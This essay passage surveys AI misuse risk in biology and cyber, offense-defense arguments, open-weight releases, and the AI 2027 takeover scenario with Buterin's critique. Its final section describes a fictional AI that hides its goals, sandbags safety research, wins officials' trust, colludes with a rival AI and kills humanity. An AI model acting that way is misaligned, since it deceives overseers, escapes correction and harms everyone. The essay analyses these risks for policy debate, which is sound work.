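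Esvelt would add that nobody could have looked up a pandemic-capable virus, because none was publicly known. If he is right, past failures are weak evidence about a world in which someone has published one. But even in that world, few people would want to kill at random, and their rarity may have protected us more than any technical barrier.

### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

The results of the largest public trial are fairly reassuring about the AI models of mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which stood in for the skills needed to work with viruses. They received only safety training. Half could use the internet, and the other half could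 also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached nearly every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

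Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest material, which a beginner can't easily spot.

The trial suggests that the models of the time could not turn most novices into competent virologists. It gives less reason to rule out a rare success, since five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, although they were given a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to get without attracting attention. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show the limits of what current models can do.

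Other evidence points to a larger effect. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology lab work. They also cite a study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for steps toward making a weapon, though earlier studies had found little or no effect. But giving the right advice on a written test doesn't show that a model can get a beginner to carry it out.

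In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and don't show that the models were dangerous. By December OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices do severe biological harm, according to Transformer.

Trained people may be the greater concern. Transformer reports that in tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, and that most of the biosecurity specialists it interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers. Whether AI mainly helps experts or novices matters for policy. Making each of a few thousand experts 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise the expected number of successful attacks by 40 percent, while giving millions of novices expert skills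 could raise it a thousandfold, even if only a tiny share of them want to do harm.

AI can also help with design. Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers used an AI model trained on biological data to design a working virus that infects bacteria, not people. They cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Someone with a design still has to make it, which is why Esvelt and many others want to screen DNA orders. In a test Anthropic reported for its Claude Opus 4.6 model in early 2026, no model could reliably produce designs that both worked and got past screening.

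### Does AI help the defenders?

AI has clear defensive uses, but there is less evidence of how much it would help in an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues expect it to speed up vaccine and drug research and help detect outbreaks early, but they find little concrete evidence of how well measures to make society more resilient to AI risks would work. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* points out that Amodei concedes technology could eventually move the balance toward defense, and it mentions Rosalind Biodefense, an OpenAI program that aims to speed up defensive work.

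AI can already help both attackers and defenders in the screening of DNA orders. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a team at Microsoft used freely available AI tools to get past the screening checks and then fixed them, so in this case defenders found the weakness first. The bioengineer Drew Endy wasn't convinced that the fix would be enough, and called it an open question whether AI can more easily design a harmful function or detect one that nobody has seen before.

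*The Four Pillars* is more confident. It argues that recognizing a dangerous thing is generally easier than creating it, so an AI good enough to disguise a pathogen should also be good enough to find it. This is often true when answers are easy to check. But in biology a reliable check may require an experiment, and screeners have to avoid stopping too many harmless orders. Endy's doubt seems reasonable, at least for designs unlike anything in nature.

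Detecting an outbreak is a different task, because any pathogen that infects many people leaves traces in them. *The Four Pillars* proposes that laboratories sequence all the genetic material in regular samples, whether or not anyone is ill, and detect any new pathogen at least a month before most people have been infected. If cases double every 3 days, the pathogen must be detected by the time about 0.1 percent of the world, or 8 million people, has been infected. The post estimates that a first version would cost less than $100 million a year. A month is far too short to produce a new vaccine but long enough to distribute stockpiled masks.

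### What barriers cost and how soon they could be ready

For masks, *The Four Pillars* favors elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters:

| Equipment | Reduction in particles breathed in | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Less than 10-fold | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | About 10- to 100-fold | $0.50–$1 |
| Elastomeric respirator | About 100- to 1,000-fold or more | $20–$80 |
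| Battery-powered respirator | About 10,000-fold | $600–$2,500 |

If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks that filter out 99% of airborne pathogen particles in each direction, the healthy person breathes in about a ten-thousandth as many as if neither wore a mask. Many respirators don't filter exhaled air, so planners would have to choose models that do.

Not everyone needs a respirator, because people who can stay at home may be safe there for a while if others keep supplying food, water and power. *The Four Pillars* cites estimates that the United States would have to protect between 12 and 45 million workers to prevent collapse, and Esvelt's own estimate is roughly 10 percent of the population. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. They last more than ten years in storage, so the cost is about $200 million a year, which is small for a defense budget.

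The post's target is for most critical workers to be able to get a respirator within 24 hours. It estimates that the United States could reach this by the end of 2027 with 30 million respirators, for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, so the plan depends on buying them well below the usual price. At $50 each, the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion.

Having the respirators in storage before an outbreak matters more than their price. If cases double every three days, each ten-day delay in handing them out multiplies the number of cases by about ten. A country that waits for the outbreak to order them would compete with other countries for the same factories.

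Germicidal light is further from being ready. Some ultraviolet lamps emit a short wavelength that kills microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layer of the skin and eyes, so people could stay in the room while the lamps are on. Esvelt put the cost in 2022 at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters. If ten people work in that space, that is $1,000 to $2,000 per worker. Common infections cost the US economy about $2,000 per worker a year, so employers would break even only if the lamps prevented at least half of those losses. Prices would have to fall a long way before lamps went into most buildings.

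Safety limits are another obstacle. When Esvelt wrote, the two main advisory bodies recommended exposure limits that differed about twentyfold, and the stricter one wanted new studies before revising its limit. Esvelt thinks higher levels will prove safe, but there were still few long-term studies. The lamps also have to be installed, so the deployment lag is probably years.

Governments have put most of their effort into medical defenses. More than two-thirds of the money requested for the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan was for medical research and products. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* says that US preparedness agencies still face limits on funding defenses that aren't drugs and don't target a particular pathogen. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that even the best-prepared nations lacked protective equipment for most key workers.

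Barriers would also work better against some pathogens than others. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) considers three scenarios, including a "fast" one and a "silent" one. In the fast scenario, a lethal disease spreads quickly from person to person, and stockpiled masks could make a large difference. In the silent scenario, much of the population is infected before anyone looks ill. Nobody would know to put on a mask, so only early detection or measures that run all the time, such as cleaner air, would help.

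The third, "saturating" scenario is the hardest to defend against, because the pathogen survives and multiplies in the environment. Avoiding sick people no longer keeps anyone safe, and buildings need clean air for as long as the danger lasts. Finland and Switzerland have shelters that could supply it to their own citizens, but *The Four Pillars* calculates that these would hold only about 0.2 percent of the world's population. It proposes working out how ordinary people could seal a building and filter its air within two weeks, using materials at hand, but describes this idea as speculative.

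### If barriers can be ready in time

If governments stockpiled good masks, cleaned the air in most buildings and detected outbreaks early, an attacker could still cause a terrible outbreak but would be much less likely to cause a global catastrophe. Strict control of knowledge would then be harder to justify, because it would slow medical research to prevent a smaller harm. Scientists could share more data, and AI companies could let more people use their models for biology.

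If barriers stay in the planning stage, the case for control gets stronger. Vaccines would come too late against a fast pathogen, so protection would depend almost entirely on keeping people from making such a pathogen. It would then be reasonable to accept slower research and less open AI models, even on fairly weak evidence that AI helps attackers.

Esvelt's plan combines the controls with the barriers, so its success depends on whether the barriers are ready before the controls fail. If the controls delay the spread of dangerous knowledge for five years and the barriers take three years to build, the barriers will be ready in time. If the barriers take ten years, then for five years many people could start a pandemic with little to stop it.

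Some controls make sense in either case. Screening DNA orders puts little burden on most scientists, and it works whether a customer got the idea from a journal or an AI model. But US law did not require it in early 2026. According to Transformer, a presidential order that would have required screening for federally funded research was withdrawn before it took effect, the deadline under its replacement passed without a new framework, and two senators then introduced a bill.

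Good barriers would still leave some reasons for control. Masks don't protect crops, which an attacker could also target, and a stockpile in the United States doesn't protect people in countries that can't afford one. Even a successful defense might require most people to stay home for months.

Nobody can recall a published genome or an AI model that people have already downloaded, but governments and companies can relax a restriction once masks and other barriers are in place. Until then, they have good reason to be slow about releasing the few things that would help an attacker most.

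## Dangerous technology in many hands: surveillance, protection and open models

Engineered pandemics are one example of a wider worry that some technology will let a few people do enormous harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that civilization might survive such a technology only if governments could watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks before they happened. The argument depends on no adequate defense arriving in time. People who expect better defenses reach nearly opposite conclusions about surveillance, secrecy and open AI models.

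### Easy nuclear weapons

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Turning it into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the physicists it shut out would have worked out the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but never all of them. Eventually many people would have known the method, and a few would have used it out of hatred, for extortion, or out of curiosity. In the more optimistic of Bostrom's two endings, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live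 without glass or electricity, under constant police surveillance.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal.
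- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

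The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization to fall within a few years, because only one group anywhere has to succeed.

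### One attacker among thousands

If each of n people has an independent chance p of attacking in a given year, then:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 10,000 people can carry out an attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one attack is about 63 percent a year, and over ten years an attack is nearly certain. Now suppose that defenses stop 999 attacks in every 1,000. The chance of a successful attack drops to about 0.1 percent a year, or 1 percent over ten years. If the technology then spreads to a million people, the risk rises to about 10 percent a year, so the defenses have to keep improving as access widens.

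Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to attack would cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 percent, because we don't know in advance how many attacks it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose 1,000 people would use the technology, and the number of attacks needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. If half of these people lose interest, 500 attackers remain, so civilization is saved only if the number needed was above 500. The probability of that is about 10 percent if we spread the chances evenly on a logarithmic scale.

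The formula treats every attacker as independent, but real attackers copy each other and may rely on the same published method. Suppose that a method has a 50 percent chance of working, and that if it works, each of the 10,000 people has a 1 in 5,000 chance of using it that year. The average risk per person is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one attack falls from 63 to about 43 percent. The expected number of attacks is unchanged, so years with any attacks have more of them on average.

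Shared weaknesses in the defense are more worrying. If there is a 1 percent chance that the defense has a flaw every attacker can exploit, the yearly risk of a successful attack rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.7 percent, and nearly all of that risk comes from the flaw. More of the same defense would do little to reduce it, but a different kind of defense might do much more.

### How good is the evidence that no defense will come?

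Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when it becomes reasonably affordable to stop attacks from doing unacceptable damage. He supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. But he argues that this can't solve the problem by itself if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

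In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the story of easy nuclear weapons shows that such a technology is conceivable but is not evidence that one exists. He has yet to see a data series showing that it is getting easier for small groups to do great harm with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say it leads to bad law.

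The lack of a trend is a good reply to the claim that the world is already becoming steadily more vulnerable, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, who mainly fears a single unforeseen discovery. Szilard could not have learned from data on earlier weapons whether a nuclear bomb would need uranium or only a battery. Still, if no evidence could show that such a discovery is unlikely, it is hard to say how much freedom people should give up to guard against it.

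### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance, and concludes that only the last two could protect against most dangers of this kind. To show what intensive policing might involve, he imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of global output.

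A surveillance system takes years to build, but an attack might come with only hours or days of warning, for example if a blogger explains how to misuse a new scientific result. Bostrom therefore suggests that states might build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism," since a later government could turn the system on for its own purposes. He also mentions that a world government could permanently end political progress if the wrong people captured it. He doesn't try to settle whether the protection is worth these dangers.

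The arithmetic shows why he thinks policing has to be global. Suppose that surveillance stops every attacker in the countries that adopt it, but 5 percent of the 10,000 capable people live in countries that refuse. Those 500 people would still create about a 5 percent chance of an attack each year, and about a 39 percent chance over ten years. On this view, a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would endanger everyone else. Global governance also has a separate purpose in the argument, because watching private citizens would not address a technology that rewards states for striking first.

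Bostrom's solution also makes an assumption about offense and defense, that attacks are hard to stop once they start but preparations are easy to detect. Preparations could be easy to detect if a project takes five people a year and needs unusual equipment. That is less likely if one person can assemble the weapon in a kitchen in an afternoon, or if the laboratory work looks the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. If preparations are easier to hide than to detect, a surveillance state would take away people's freedom and still fail to protect them.

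Past attempts to control weapons have worked best where there was something physical to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Software depends on no such scarce material once people have copies of it, so controlling it would probably take more effort and achieve less.

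### d/acc: making targets harder to attack

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, starts from the opposite premise. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed d/acc, a program to develop defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. The essay describes four kinds of defense:

- Protection from large physical threats, such as infrastructure that keeps working during a war or disaster.
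- Protection from germs, such as clean air, vaccines and early detection of outbreaks.
- Protection from cyberattacks, such as encryption and more secure software.
- Protection from manipulation, through tools that help people judge what is true without a central authority deciding for them.

The program later grew. At a 2024 summit, Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) also lists longevity, technology for the brain and decentralized AI.

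Buterin's political argument is that better defense reduces the need for control. Surveillance has to cover everyone who might be an attacker, while an air filter works no matter who released the pathogen. In the example with 10,000 people, defenses that stop 999 attacks in 1,000 reduce the yearly risk to 0.1 percent without anyone knowing who the 10,000 are. Decentralized defenses also give people some protection against their own governments, whose power Bostrom's system would greatly increase.

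One objection is that some defenses also help attackers. Encryption protects both dissidents and people planning an attack, and decentralized AI gives everyone access to capable models. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of Grover, an AI model that can both write and detect fake news articles. When researchers used the detector to filter Grover's own output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Someone who wants to spread fake news could use a public detector in the same way. Good protection against disease could even make a state more willing to use a pandemic weapon, because its own people would be at less risk.

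Defense may also be impossible against some threats, such as a large nuclear attack on a city. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted every attempt to make a vaccine. Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that having offense ahead in one domain isn't by itself a failure. Nuclear deterrence supports this, but deterrence doesn't work on someone who is willing to die, so it wouldn't stop the people Bostrom worries about most.

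A third objection is that politics may matter more than technology. Buterin's essay uses mountainous Switzerland to suggest that easy defense helps free societies last. But Afghanistan is mountainous too, and few people would call its governments free. Institutions also determine whether people use defenses that already exist, such as good masks or free security updates. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms during the Cold War. Both superpowers knew the danger and could have removed most of it by disarming, which required no new technology.

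These objections weaken the claim that defensive technology can replace control, but they don't defeat the case for such technology. Buterin seems to accept some of this. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) reports that he also proposed legal liability for AI users, deployers and developers, and a worldwide hardware-based "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. A pause on that scale would need the kind of international control that d/acc is otherwise meant to avoid.

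### When does publishing help defenders more?

The same disagreement arises on a smaller scale whenever researchers decide whether to publish something dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, because people might use it for fake news and fake reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would build their own version anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy didn't keep anyone safe. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released a copy, partly to show how easy it was.

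Shevlane and Dafoe think the critics borrowed these arguments too quickly. Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession," and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. How much defenders gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

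Software flaws do well on most of these tests. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own, programmers can usually fix it within weeks, and many programs update themselves, though adoption can take much longer, as the PHP emergency showed. Other kinds of knowledge do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete solution was to replace the locks in each building by hand with a system that had no master key. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still. It would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities and done almost nothing to help either protect its own.

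Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to be less like software flaws than AI researchers assume, because it often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This exploits people's trust in familiar voices, which no programmer can patch. Checking every call for synthetic speech might be possible, but it would mean monitoring private conversations and falsely accusing some callers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count the other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and economic growth, which could still outweigh the harm.

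### The marginal-risk test

People who defend open-weight models often propose judging a model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. This test rules out some bad arguments, since withholding a model protects nobody if what it explains is already in every library. A fair version of the test also counts how much the model helps defenders.

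The answer depends heavily on the comparison, as a recent release shows. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks, but kept general coding. It said it didn't want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

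| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro adds no hacking ability that people couldn't already get by downloading DeepSeek's model, but it adds a great deal compared with Moonshot's previous model. If every developer compares its model with the best one already released, each release looks harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Ten releases that each raise the chance of a successful attack by a tenth would multiply it by about 2.6. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the excuse that someone else will publish soon, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

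Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This is probably because a model that is good at writing and understanding code is also good at breaking it. If so, developers can't remove most of the hacking ability without making the model worse at programming, which is what many users want it for.

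Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may still be more durable than training the model to refuse harmful requests, because users can undo the refusals in a model they have downloaded. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, reports on a test of how far AI models would help terrorists, in which open-weight models altered to remove their refusals had almost no guardrails left. Restoring missing knowledge is possible but takes more work, because someone has to find the material and train the model further.

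The removals also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This work requires a model that is good at finding flaws, so the version that solved 90.5 percent of the tasks would have suited it better. China's government faced the same problem that month when it proposed export controls on AI. A ban on exporting tools that generate malware would do defenders little harm, but the draft would also restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities, which defenders use every day.

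### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Closed models usually reach a dangerous capability first, and open ones follow. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) argues that society should use this delay, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

Toner agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, but doubts that anyone can permanently keep that capability from attackers. Although training the world's best model costs more and more, the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A system that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch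 anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Long-term nonproliferation of AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year.

So Toner wants to use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive software with the newest models, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease detection. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for this kind of adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do. Toner also supports modest delays in releasing open models, and better forecasts of what they will soon be able to do.

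Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous capability, and 12 months later an open model gives 10,000 people the means to attack. If defenses take 18 months to prepare, starting when the closed model gains the capability, there will be six months without a defense. By the earlier arithmetic, the chance of an attack in that time is about 39 percent. Holding back the open model for six more months would remove this gap, and so would starting on the defenses six months earlier because someone forecast the capability correctly.

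The results for Moonshot's models suggest that buffers in cybersecurity can be short. In July 2026 government testers in Britain and the United States found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, puts K3's overall score at 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. The gap was larger than K3's other results would suggest, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes the model as close to the Western leaders on popular benchmarks.

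Fourteen weeks after launching K3, Moonshot had a successor, K3.1 Pro, that scored 81 percent on Moonshot's own test, where K3 had scored 33.3 percent. That test is different from the earlier one, so the score doesn't show that K3.1 Pro had caught up with the closed models of July, and Moonshot says it is still behind the best closed models of October. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) also found that closed models were clearly better at the hardest and longest operations, although the gap on some long tasks might be shrinking. But if Toner is right, the distance to the best model is the wrong thing to measure. A hospital with old software needs to know when attackers can freely download a model good enough to break into it, and a better closed model doesn't change that date.

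Developers can make better use of the buffer by giving defenders access first. Grover's developers did something similar in 2019, letting researchers request the largest model by email for several months before its public release. Patch the Planet, the OpenAI program through which researchers found the PHP flaws, is good evidence that early access can help, though waiting for a few overworked developers to fix flaws can use up most of the time gained.

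Moonshot's schedule gave defenders much less time. It offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4. Defenders therefore had at most 12 days to use the model before attackers could run it without supervision. Many companies take longer than that to install a single update.

Toner accepts that adaptation could fail, for example if several new threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes models that people already have much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that try to take control themselves.

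### Which policies depend on the balance

| Policy | If no good defense will be ready in time | If good defenses can be ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of everyone | Possibly worth its dangers, provided that it can detect preparations | A great loss of freedom for little extra safety |
| Long-term secrecy about dangerous research | Keeps attackers from learning methods that nobody can stop | Keeps out people who could find and spread a solution |
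| Releasing the weights of very capable models | Permanently adds attackers | Lets more defenders find and fix weaknesses |
| Giving defenders access first | Reduces the damage a little | Prevents many attacks |
| Testing what new models can do | Shows what to restrict | Shows what to prepare for |

The case for surveillance, long-term secrecy or open release can reverse depending on whether offense or defense has the advantage. That balance can also differ between fields, so a government could reasonably encourage open tools for finding software flaws while restricting the few biological findings that have no defense. It would be a mistake to judge openness in general from the field one knows best, as Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers did.

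Early access for defenders, tests of new models and short delays before an open release make sense whether defense turns out to be easy or hard. They have fairly small drawbacks if it is easy, and if it is hard, they give people some warning and some time to look for an alternative, such as closer control of materials or equipment.

Mistakes in either direction can do serious harm. A surveillance system can be almost as hard to undo as an open release, because the officials who would have to dismantle it benefit from it. While the balance between offense and defense in a field is unclear, this is a reason to prefer measures that expire on a fixed date, such as a one-year delay, over measures that a later government or developer could not undo.

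## AI takeover: the AI 2027 scenario and its critics

Society may have time to prepare for people who misuse AI, but an attack by AI systems themselves is harder to prepare for because people may be relying on the same systems to build their defenses. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how such an attack could succeed. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the scenario's "race" ending, a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) kills almost everyone in 2030.

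The story implies that people are safe only if the most capable AI is aligned. This assumes that a misaligned AI with a short lead can overcome everything people and other AIs could use to resist it. Vitalik Buterin thinks it probably couldn't, at least not easily.

### The race ending, step by step

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research. Its training has also given it a drive to gain knowledge and influence, which it hides. OpenBrain's researchers notice warning signs, including that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to the model, which suggests it has been holding back. But the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes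 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

From then on, the AI has to get past a series of defenses:

| When | What the AI does | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 | The older AIs that check its work, and the people who read their warnings |
| Late 2027 | Agent-5 wins the trust of executives and officials | Their judgment, and their willingness to switch it off |
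| 2028 | Agent-5 gets a role in the military and directs factories that make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Human control of weapons and industry |
| 2029 | Agent-5 and China's AI secretly agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, under cover of a peace treaty | The rivalry between the two AIs, and the international monitors |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with pathogens that cause no symptoms until it triggers them | Disease detection, barriers and medicine |
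| Mid-2030 | Drones kill the survivors | Bunkers, submarines and any remaining armed forces |

Only the last two steps are attacks in the ordinary sense, and by then the AI already runs the factories and much of the military. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a plausible chance of keeping control, because they could still switch Agent-5 off. The most important contest is therefore between the AI's deception and human oversight, and it takes place more than two years before the AI releases any pathogen.

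Agent-5 could win that contest without superhuman persuasion. *AI 2027* explains that the story would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe Agent-5 is safe.

AI 2027 is informed guesswork. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it compares predicting the AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The exercises and comments can make a sequence of events seem plausible, but they don't measure how often the AI would win at each step. If the AI had an independent 80 percent chance at each of the six steps, it would get through all of them only about 26 percent of the time. But an AI that failed at one step might find another way around, and success at the early steps makes the later ones much easier.

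### Where the authors' forecasts stand

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

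Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculate that this puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

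These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, not whether it will be misaligned or could defeat humanity. But the sooner these capabilities arrive, the less time defenders have. Buterin says his own argument gets stronger the later superhuman AI arrives.

### Buterin's reply: both sides get the technology

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that a world capable of developing those cures should also be able to protect people from a pathogen.

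Buterin estimates that, among existing kinds of defense, better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, prompt testing threefold and stronger immune systems one and a half times. Together, they would cut it by a factor of 18. Each case of a disease as contagious as measles would then infect fewer than one other person, instead of about 15, and the disease would die out. Constant genetic monitoring would also make it hard for a pathogen to infect the whole world unnoticed. Buterin admits that it may be unrealistic to install all this quickly in today's world. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

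These defenses don't have to work perfectly. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. This argument is sensible for an AI that loses little by waiting, but weaker for one that expects its developers to replace it within months and so risks little by attacking.

Buterin names three conditions for defense to work. Local authorities must run physical security without all depending on the leading AI. The leading AI must not be able to hack all their defenses at once. It also must not control public opinion so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

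Buterin thinks the first could go either way. He expects defenders to eventually win against hackers, because developers with highly capable AI can find the flaws in critical software before releasing it. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he argues, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. In the scenario, however, OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, so software could still contain a deliberate flaw even if it had no accidental ones.

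Buterin wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, to help them resist persuasion. If universal adoption takes too long, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have them. Such an assistant could expose a false claim or a scam. It might have more trouble with Agent-5, which gives mostly excellent advice and influences people partly by leaving out arguments against its interests, because the assistant would have to notice the omissions.

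### Who has an aligned AI?

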